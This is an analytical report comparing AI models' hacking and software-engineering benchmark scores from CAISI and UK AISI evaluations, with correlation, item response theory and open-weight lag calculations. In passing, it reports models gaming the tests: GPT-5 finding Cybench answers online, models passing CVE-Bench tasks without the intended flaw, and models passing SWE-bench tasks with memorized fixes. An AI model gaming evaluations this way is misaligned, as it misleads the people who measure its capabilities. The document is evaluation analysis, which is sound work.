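| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 63.0 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Opus 4 | Anthropic | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 42.6 | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 56.2 | 40.0 | 50.5 |
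| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 54.8 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 44.6 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 25.4 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

The models rank in a similar order on SWE-bench Verified and CVE-Bench, and the order is identical without gpt-oss. The Cybench order differs more from the SWE-bench Verified order, mainly because gpt-oss ranks second on Cybench and sixth on SWE-bench Verified.

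### Calculating the correlations

CAISI published no correlations, so the following calculation is this reference's own. The average scores are 50.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 43.2% on Cybench and 46.3% on CVE-Bench. The next step is to find how far each model is from the average on two of the tests, here SWE-bench and Cybench, and multiply the two distances:

| Model | SWE-bench, distance from average | Cybench, distance from average | Product |
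|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5 | 30.3 | 380.2 |
| Opus 4 | 16.2 | 3.7 | 60.7 |
| gpt-oss | −7.9 | 6.3 | −49.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 5.7 | −3.2 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.3 | −3.2 | −13.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | −5.9 | −7.7 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −25.1 | −26.5 | 663.3 |

A product is positive when a model is above average on both tests or below average on both, and negative when it is above average on one and below average on the other. The products, calculated from unrounded distances, add up to 1,067.5.

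The squared distances add up to 1,196.9 for SWE-bench, 1,753.5 for Cybench and 1,405.5 for CVE-Bench. The correlation between SWE-bench and Cybench is therefore

r = 1,067.5 / √(1,196.9 × 1,753.5) = 0.74

The same steps give the other two correlations:

SWE-bench with CVE-Bench: r = 1,139.5 / √(1,196.9 × 1,405.5) = 0.88

Cybench with CVE-Bench: r = 1,250.4 / √(1,753.5 × 1,405.5) = 0.80

For these seven models, the software score predicts a cyber score about as well as the other cyber score does. SWE-bench scores predict CVE-Bench scores at least as well as Cybench scores do. Using log-odds instead of percentages hardly changes the results, which become 0.77, 0.88 and 0.80.

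These correlations are imprecise, though, because they come from only seven models. Their 95% confidence intervals are −0.04 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.74, 0.37 to 0.98 for 0.88, and 0.11 to 0.97 for 0.80. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the three correlations could easily be due to chance.

SWE-bench also has an advantage as a predictor because it has more tasks. With the same invented standard deviation of 0.4 as in earlier sections, the standard error of a score is about ten percentage points on CVE-Bench's 15 tasks, six on Cybench's 40, and two on SWE-bench Verified's 498. Kimi's 14-point lead over V3.1 on CVE-Bench amounts to about two tasks. Random error tends to weaken a correlation, and when the two cyber tests are compared with each other, both scores have large errors. If each had several hundred tasks, the cyber tests might have tracked each other more closely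 than either tracked SWE-bench.

### Leaving out R1

DeepSeek R1 alone supplies 663 of the 1,067.5 in the sum of products, or 62%. GPT-5 supplies another 36%, so the remaining five models together contribute almost nothing. Without R1, the correlations fall:

| Pair of tests | All seven models | Without R1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Cybench | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| SWE-bench with CVE-Bench | 0.88 | 0.85 |
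| Cybench with CVE-Bench | 0.80 | 0.68 |

If GPT-5 is left out as well, the correlation between SWE-bench and Cybench drops to 0.15. The link with CVE-Bench is much sturdier.

One reason to keep R1 in is that it was bad at both hacking and software engineering, as expected if the two skills are linked. Removing the model at the bottom of the range also tends to lower a correlation, because the remaining models are more alike.

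However, R1 may have done badly for a reason unrelated to either skill. It scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test that needs no tools, less than three points below the best of the seven models. But it was far behind on all three tests that required it to work as an agent. A model that uses tools clumsily will fail at both hacking and bug fixing, however much it knows about them. R1's low scores are therefore decent evidence that both kinds of test need a competent agent, and weaker evidence that a model good at coding will also be good at hacking.

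DeepSeek's three models also allow a comparison within one company. From R1 to R1-0528, scores rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, 19 on Cybench and 9 on CVE-Bench. From R1-0528 to V3.1, they rose by another 10 points on SWE-bench, but by only 4.5 on Cybench and less than one on CVE-Bench. The larger software gain came with the larger cyber gains, as expected if the skills are linked. But the second step suggests that a developer can make a model noticeably better at fixing bugs while barely improving its hacking.

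### GPT-5 and gpt-oss

GPT-5 scored almost 27 points higher than Opus 4 on Cybench and about four points lower on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified gap is small enough to be due to chance, so the two models were roughly equal at fixing bugs. The Cybench gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Models got some of these passes without using the skill being tested. When CAISI reviewed the logs, it saw that GPT-5 had found a Cybench answer online in three cases and that several models, including Opus 4, had passed CVE-Bench tasks without using the intended flaw. The three cases can't explain GPT-5's lead. A score of 73.5% on 40 tasks requires at least five attempts per task, or 200 in all, so they added at most 1.5 points if they came from the same runs.

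GPT-5 scored far higher than Opus 4 on Cybench, but the two scored about the same on CVE-Bench, at 65.6% and 66.7% respectively. The software score was therefore a good guide to how they compared on the real web flaws in CVE-Bench, but a bad guide to how they compared on the competition puzzles in Cybench.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the same month as GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, so release dates don't complicate a comparison of the three. GPT-5 beat the other two on every test. The order of the two open-weight models, V3.1 and gpt-oss, was different for software engineering and hacking. V3.1 beat gpt-oss by 12 points on SWE-bench but lost to it by 9.5 points on Cybench and 5.5 on CVE-Bench.

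A straight line fitted to all seven models predicts Cybench scores of 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 36% for its gpt-oss from their SWE-bench scores. GPT-5 scored 19 points above its prediction and gpt-oss 13 points above, while the other five models, all from other developers, scored below theirs. Among those five, the correlation between SWE-bench and Cybench scores is 0.98, or 0.99 without R1. This is weak evidence because there are only five models and they were singled out after the results were known, but it suggests that the relation between the two scores differs by developer. OpenAI's o1 had also done relatively better on Cybench than on software engineering in the joint tests of December 2024.

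### Mathematics and science as a control

OpenAI's models may lead on Cybench because of their mathematical reasoning, since many of the puzzles are about cryptography. GPT-5 beat Opus 4 by 25 points on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and by a similar margin on Cybench. gpt-oss also beat Opus 4 on both, despite being far behind it on SWE-bench and CVE-Bench. Kimi doesn't fit this explanation, because it came second in mathematics but only tied for fourth on Cybench.

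The mathematics scores, along with those on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, also help to check whether general ability alone explains the link between software and cyber scores. If it does, tests that involve no programming should predict the cyber scores equally well. These are the correlations across all seven models, again calculated from CAISI's table:

| Predictor | With Cybench | With CVE-Bench |
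|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

School competition mathematics predicted Cybench scores as well as software engineering did, so the correlation of 0.74 is poor evidence of a particular link between programming and hacking. But the software score predicted CVE-Bench scores much better than mathematics or science did. That makes sense, since exploiting a flaw in a web application and fixing a bug in a public project both require a model to navigate a large, real program. With so few models, though, even the difference between 0.88 and 0.52 could be partly luck.

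### The American lead over DeepSeek

CAISI found that the gap between the best American model and DeepSeek V3.1 was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Press accounts of the full report give a range of 20% to 80%. The table supports reading these as relative differences, with software near the bottom of the range and hacking at the top:

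| Test | Best American model | DeepSeek V3.1 | Extra tasks solved | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.7% | 54.8% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Cybench | 73.5% | 40.0% | 84% | 1.43 |
| CVE-Bench | 66.7% | 36.7% | 82% | 1.24 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 77.6% | 18% | 1.19 |
| GPQA | 86.9% | 79.3% | 10% | 0.55 |

In log-odds, the lead on SWE-bench was no larger than the lead in science and less than half the lead in mathematics. Software stands out on SWE-bench only because scores there were lower, and at lower scores the same gap in odds makes a larger relative difference in scores. CAISI's finding also drew on Breakpoint, where the software gap may have been wider.

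The American models' lead in hacking was two and a half to three times as large, in log-odds, as their lead on SWE-bench. DeepSeek V3.1 was moderately behind at fixing bugs but far behind at both kinds of hacking. A government that judged DeepSeek's hacking ability by its SWE-bench score would have greatly underestimated how far it trailed the American models.

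## The US institute's 2026 scores and its single capability scale

In 2026, CAISI used harder hacking and software engineering tests than in 2025 and summed up each model's results in a single number. The scores come from its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its July assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Together the two reports cover seven American and Chinese models, all released between about February and June 2026, so release dates matter little here, as in the joint tests of 2024.

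### From task results to points

CAISI's method comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The function σ turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The log-odds of success are θ − δ, so this is the log-odds scale from the first section with a separate difficulty for each task. Only the difference between θ and δ matters, so the scale has no natural zero.

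CAISI estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, by finding the values that best fit a record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high θ. The models don't all have to attempt the same tasks, as long as their sets of tasks overlap enough.

In May, CAISI fitted the scale to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. Cyber and software engineering therefore each count for a fifth of the total, regardless of how many tasks they contain.

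CAISI then converts the abilities into points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points in May and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14.1). Each score has a 95% confidence interval of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

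The scale also predicts each model's chance of solving a task of known difficulty:

| Model | Points | Task at 800 points | Task at 1000 points | Task at 1200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 93% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 43% | 19% | 7% |

Ordinary benchmark scores show smaller gaps than these, partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. On CAISI's hacking test, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%, which makes GPT-5.5's odds only about five times as high. Suppose DeepSeek has a 5% chance on one task, 50% on a second and 95% on a third, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each, GPT-5.5 would have chances of 43%, 93% and over 99%, for an average of 79%. The ratio of odds calculated from those two averages is only about four. A lead in points therefore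 can't be compared with the log-odds leads in earlier sections, which were calculated from average scores.

### What a single number assumes

If each model has only one θ, a model with ten times another's odds of success on software tasks must also have ten times its odds on hacking tasks. The scale can't represent a model that is good at hacking but poor at programming, and would give it a score in between. Because the method assumes that hacking skill follows software skill, the overall scores can't show whether it does.

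A sudden jump in hacking would also be hard to see. If a new model improved by the equivalent of 400 points in hacking and not at all in the other four domains, its overall score would rise by very roughly 80 points. On CAISI's chart, this would look like a small improvement in all five domains.

CAISI says it chose this version of IRT because it is simple and predicts results well. More complex versions let some tasks separate strong from weak models more sharply than others, or give each model several abilities. Good predictions overall are some evidence that a single ability explains most of the results, but the fit could still be poor in one domain.

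In July, CAISI fitted a separate scale to the hacking tests. This is useful because a model can compare differently with others on hacking than it does overall. GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the overall scale, but about level with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on the cyber scale. The July report has no such scale for software engineering, although CAISI could have built one from its results on three software benchmarks. With both scales, it could have compared hacking and software ability across many more than seven models.

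### The three new tests

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks that CAISI took from a training platform at Arizona State University. The scores in the July report suggest that each model had one attempt per task. GPT-5.5's 70.5%, for example, equals 201 of 285 tasks, and the standard errors of about three points match what single attempts would give. The test has seven times as many tasks as Cybench, so its scores are considerably more precise.

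*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when it already knows about a flaw. Lee and Brumley argue that other security benchmarks record only success or failure, so they can't show where a model got stuck. Their benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model can earn up to 16 flags, each checked by a program. The first is for reaching the faulty code and the last is for taking full control.

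CAISI reports the share of available flags that a model captures. A model that captured four of 16 flags on every flaw would score 25% without producing a complete attack. Each attempt ends after 300 messages, whereas CAISI's other agent tests have token budgets. Lee and Brumley prefer to limit turns because a cost limit would penalise expensive models and a time limit would penalise those with slow servers.

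PortBench is a software engineering test that CAISI created and has not published. The model gets a command-line tool, a program that people run by typing text commands, and has to rewrite it in a different programming language. It might have to rewrite a Python word counter in Rust. Hidden tests check that the new version behaves like the old one, perhaps by giving both an empty file. The score is the share of tests that the new version passes, so a half-working program earns partial credit.

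### Scores for seven models

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro appear in both reports, and their scores match once rounded, so the two sets of results can go in one table. All scores are percentages. Scores with a decimal come from the July report, and most of the whole numbers come from the May report.

| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench | PortBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
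| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 | 40.7 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6 | 57.2 | 80.1 | 89.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4 | 38.1 | 60.7 | 87.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | – | 60 | 79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 | 21.4 | 41.7 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 | – | 43.8 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32 | – | 41 | 73 |

CAISI used the same scaffold and token budgets in both reports. It allowed one million weighted tokens per task on CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. For the July report, it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external safety filters switched off, so refusals probably had little effect on their hacking scores.

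DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking test is partly an estimate. CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used item response theory (IRT) to estimate the results on the rest. IRT assigns each task a difficulty and the model an ability, then uses them to calculate the model's chance of solving the tasks it wasn't given. If CAISI estimated DeepSeek's ability from all five domains, the model's software results influenced its hacking score, and the two would agree partly because of the method.

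### How closely hacking and software scores agree

CAISI published no correlations for these scores, so this report calculates them using the same method as for 2025. The average scores are 47.7% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 57.9% on PortBench and 79.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The squared distances from these averages add up to 1,407, 1,656 and 256, respectively.

CTF-Archive-Diamond with PortBench: r = 1,476.8 / √(1,407.2 × 1,656.0) = 0.97

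CTF-Archive-Diamond with SWE-bench Verified: r = 451.2 / √(1,407.2 × 256.3) = 0.75

PortBench with SWE-bench Verified: r = 535.7 / √(1,656.0 × 256.3) = 0.82

The hacking scores correlated very closely with the PortBench scores, and more closely than the two software tests correlated with each other. The pattern is similar in log-odds, with correlations of 0.97, 0.71 and 0.79.

Seven models is a small sample. The correlation of 0.97 between hacking and PortBench has a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to over 0.99, so the link is almost certainly real for models like these. The correlation of 0.75 between hacking and SWE-bench Verified is on the edge of statistical significance, with an interval from about 0 to 0.96.

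The table below gives the correlations again with certain models left out:

| Models included | CTF-Archive-Diamond with PortBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond with SWE-bench Verified | PortBench with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Without DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Without GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Without GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

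The correlation with PortBench hardly changes when DeepSeek is left out, so it is not due to DeepSeek's partly estimated score. It also does not depend on the two strongest models, since it is still 0.90 among the other five.

As with the 2025 scores, the science tests offer a rough check on whether general ability explains the agreement. Across the seven models, the hacking scores correlate at 0.87 with GPQA and 0.77 with FrontierScience, a newer test of expert scientific reasoning. SWE-bench Verified thus predicted hacking no better than science questions did. PortBench predicted hacking better than SWE-bench Verified and the science tests, and its correlation with hacking is still 0.93 after removing the part of each score that GPQA predicts. However, GPQA is an imprecise control because all seven models scored between 87% and 96% on it.

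A high correlation also allows for exceptions. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, but GLM-5.2 scored 18 points lower on PortBench. A government that looked only at this software score would have underestimated GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

### The weakness of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the benchmark had faulty tests, and models had already seen answers in training.

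To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found that 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one problem, the hidden tests called a new function by a name that wasn't in the task description, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

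A model that has memorized the original fix can still pass such a test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a setting from Django's release notes that was exactly what the hidden tests required. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

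CAISI's own scores fit this account. Mythos Preview's score of 89.6% means it passed 438 of the 489 problems CAISI used. Even if the 11 problems CAISI left out were all among the flawed ones, the 489 would still include 71 flawed problems and 418 others. Mythos Preview must therefore have passed at least 20 problems that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. By the same arithmetic, Opus 4.8 passed at least eight. The models may have guessed what the tests required, but remembering the published fix would have been easier.

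The SWE-bench Verified scores are also bunched near the top, with the seven models spanning 17 points, compared with 39 on PortBench. Bunching makes any distortion matter more, although it doesn't lower a correlation by itself. If remembered answers added six points to one model's score, that would be about a third of the range on SWE-bench Verified but less than a sixth on PortBench.

CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so models may have seen some of its solutions. They are much less likely to have seen the answers to PortBench, which is held out. The close agreement between the two benchmarks suggests that any exposure to solutions had little effect on the order of the models.

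A non-government analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, supports this. It found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but by only 4 to 6 on public ones. In CAISI's results, however, the two open-weight models don't seem to have gained more from public tests than the others. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, scored nearly the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on both software tests.

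The case for the held-out test depends heavily on one model, GPT-5.5. Without it, the correlation between hacking and SWE-bench Verified scores rises from 0.75 to 0.93, almost as high as the correlation with PortBench. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on hacking, while straight lines fitted to the other six models predict 46% from its SWE-bench Verified score and 63% from its PortBench score.

Contamination could explain why GPT-5.5 is the exception, if the Claude models had memorized more of the SWE-bench answers. Alternatively, GPT-5.5 may have made better use of extra tokens, since CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench had twice the token budget of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss also did better at hacking in 2025 than their SWE-bench scores predicted, which suggests a lasting difference between developers. GPT-5.4 mini counts against that idea, because its hacking score was about four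 points below the line for all seven models.

Better public software tests are hard to find. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. Models can't show progress on unsolvable tasks, which may be one reason why McFadyen and colleagues at AISI found that newer models hardly gained on SWE-Bench Pro but gained a lot on hacking.

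### Differences between hacking tests

GPT-5.5 scored 4.9 points higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 16.5 points lower on ExploitBench. The CTF-Archive-Diamond gap is 14 of the 285 tasks, little larger than its standard error of about four points, so the two models may be equally good at capture the flag tasks. They also performed about equally in AISI's tests on expert-level tasks.

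The second gap is much larger, though the real uncertainty is probably several points rather than the roughly one point given by CAISI's standard errors. Errors that small would be right for about 2,000 independent results, roughly the number of flags in three attempts at all 41 flaws. But the flags for one flaw are not independent, because a model that never reaches the faulty code can't capture any of the later flags.

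Lee and Brumley's results make it unlikely that the gap is due to chance. In their main test, Mythos Preview captured the final flag on 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 came close on only one. They used the public version of GPT-5.5, which may have had stricter safeguards than the version CAISI tested. Their presentation also makes the gap look larger than CAISI's percentages do, because CAISI's score includes the early flags, which most strong models can capture.

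A single cyber scale has the same problem as a single overall scale, because it can't rank GPT-5.5 above Mythos Preview for one kind of hacking and below it for another. A model's place on the scale can therefore depend on the choice of tests. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the cyber scale using ExploitBench alone, and gave it a wider confidence interval for that reason. The interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but may not account for Kimi K3 being better or worse at other kinds of hacking.

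ExploitBench scores also varied between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The institutes gave no reason for the change.

Only four of the seven models have ExploitBench scores. Across those four, ExploitBench scores have a correlation of 0.78 with CTF-Archive-Diamond, 0.90 with PortBench and 0.88 with SWE-bench Verified. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these figures are weak evidence. They provide no evidence that the two hacking tests agree better with each other than with the software tests.

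### Criticism of the scale and the choice of tests

DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) summarise CAISI's wider result as a growing gap between open models and the American frontier.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions that result. It suggests that the centre probably has a political agenda, but gives no evidence that politics affected the scores. Its stronger objection is that an independent index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. However, the two measures use different tests, so both could be correct about what they measure.

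CAISI responds to the charge of selective testing by saying that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. Committing in advance rules out the bias of running many benchmarks and keeping the ones that suit the tester, but it doesn't show that the set was fair. The chart CAISI used to illustrate the disagreement shows benchmarks from its set on which DeepSeek trailed, so the gap looks more uniform than it was.

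The size of the gap depends a great deal on the test:

| Test | Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 70.5% | 32% | 5.1 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78.0% | 43.8% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| GPQA | Natural sciences | 95.5% | 90.4% | 2.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81.0% | 73.6% | 1.5 |
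| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79.0% | 73.5% | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96.4% | 96.4% | 1.0 |

The overall score weights the five domains equally, so it combines large gaps between the models in some domains, such as hacking, with almost no gap in others, such as mathematics. A user who cares mostly about one domain may therefore see a wider or narrower gap than the overall score shows. Equal weighting is easy to defend as simple and neutral, but there is no strong reason to think it is right for any particular purpose.

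In the 2025 results, DeepSeek V3.1 trailed much further in hacking than in bug fixing. In the table, V4 Pro shows the same contrast if SWE-bench Verified is the software test, but on PortBench its software gap is nearly as large as its hacking gap. Some of the contrast in 2025 may therefore have come from the choice of software test.

The small number of AI models is another concern. Jiang (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warns that methods like CAISI's can mislead when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). CAISI had 35 models, far fewer than the number of students who sit a typical standardised exam, and they are not independent because many are successive versions from the same few developers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a methods report for NIST, found that explicit statistical models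 can improve estimates of uncertainty and reveal how hard individual tasks are. This supports CAISI's general approach but doesn't show that one ability score per AI model is enough.

Outsiders can't easily settle these questions because nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, the test whose results agree best with the hacking results. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its capability scale, but the July report describes PortBench in two sentences and the scale in about a page. If CAISI released the fitted abilities for all 35 models, with separate ones for hacking and software, others could check the link between the two without seeing the secret tasks.

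The centre's more recent publications don't include new hacking or software scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much AI helps people do a task. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) In October, the centre and the company Scale AI jointly produced DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, according to FedScoop.

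Concerns about the centre's independence have grown since the July report. In November, ABC News reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to findings being changed or toned down. The request came after the evaluations discussed here, so it is no reason to doubt their scores. The centre's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, which limits how many models and tasks it can cover.

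## How far open-weight models lag in cyber and in software

Open-weight models offer another way to check whether hacking skill follows software skill. They usually trail the best closed models, and the lag is the number of months between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. If the best closed model released in January scores 40% on a hacking test and an open-weight model released in June scores the same, the lag in hacking is five months. If hacking skill simply follows software skill, the lag in software should also be about five months.

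Equal lags in cyber and software would be only weak evidence that the two skills are linked, because a model that is five months behind in everything will lag equally in any two skills. Unequal lags are more informative, because they mean a developer has caught up faster in one skill than the other.

Lag estimates are imprecise because leading models come out weeks or months apart. If an open-weight model is slightly weaker than one closed model, its lag is measured from the release of an earlier one, which can add two months.

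### GLM-5.2

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail in hacking. On AISI's 70 narrow tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. It also matched them when AISI used its full suite of 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens.

On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. The whole difference from the four-month lag comes from matching GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released just 73 days later. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

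GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a stall can reflect either weak hacking or weak long-term planning. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at every level, which makes a problem with long tasks somewhat more likely. But the next step may have required a skill that the narrow tasks don't test.

CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall. These matches imply a lag of about four months in hacking and six months overall. CAISI gave no separate lag for software, but it must be longer than four months on PortBench, the held-out test, because GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6 there.

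The gaps between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 in log-odds are:

CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking): ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.393/0.607) = 0.27

PortBench (software): ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.417/0.583) = 0.74

GLM-5.2 was nearly three times as far behind in software as in hacking. The two gaps differ by 0.47, with a standard error of about 0.3 if the scores for Opus 4.6 are as uncertain as those of similar models. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

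The measured lag depends even more on the choice of software test. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.6 by only 0.21, slightly less than in hacking. PortBench is the better guide because it is held out. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, well above where it ranks on PortBench.

Task length might also explain the pattern. Most SWE-bench Verified bugs would take an engineer less than an hour, while PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole program. GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.6 on the bugs and the separate hacking tasks, and further behind on PortBench and The Last Ones. The model may be worse at long tasks of either kind. If so, its hacking skill could still track its software skill on tasks of similar length. This is conjecture, since neither institute has compared hacking and software tasks of matched length for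 these models.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which puts it about eight months behind the frontier overall. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag is about two months.

AISI found a shorter lag of five months on its narrow hacking tasks, where it judged V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reads AISI's chart as placing V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so on Clark's reading the lag could be five to eight months, and the apparent difference from CAISI's overall figure might disappear.

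On the cyber range The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released, so V4 Pro's lag on this range must be longer than seven months. AISI's headline figure for the two open-weight models together, however, is a lag of four to seven months.

Unlike GLM-5.2, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by similar amounts in hacking and held-out software:

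| Test | GLM-5.2's gap to Opus 4.6, in log-odds | DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| PortBench (held-out software) | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public software) | 0.21 | 0.30 |

V4 Pro's two gaps of 0.59 and 0.65 are what one would expect if hacking ability tracks software engineering ability. However, its hacking score is partly an estimate, which may make the gaps look more alike than they are.

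The two open-weight models scored about the same on PortBench, but GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher in hacking and also got further on The Last Ones. Models that are about equally good at software can therefore differ noticeably in hacking.

These lags are measured at equal token budgets, and would probably be shorter at equal cost. UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times. Extra runs help a model that succeeds occasionally, but not one that always gets stuck at the same step. CAISI also compared costs for V4 Pro but left out PortBench, its held-out software test, so there is no equivalent figure for that test.

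### Whether the lag in hacking is shrinking

In internal tests, AISI found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The 2026 lag of four to seven months is shorter, but it is based on only two models, and V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside that range.

A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in skill, because closed models have been improving quickly. If the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can do tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. The earlier lag of six to ten months would have meant tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long at the same rate, or 1.7 to 2.4 times as long at the slower doubling time of eight months. The 2025 comparison includes models from before progress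 sped up in late 2024, so the earlier gap was probably somewhere between these two estimates. The gap in skill has probably shrunk less than the lag in months suggests, if it has shrunk at all.

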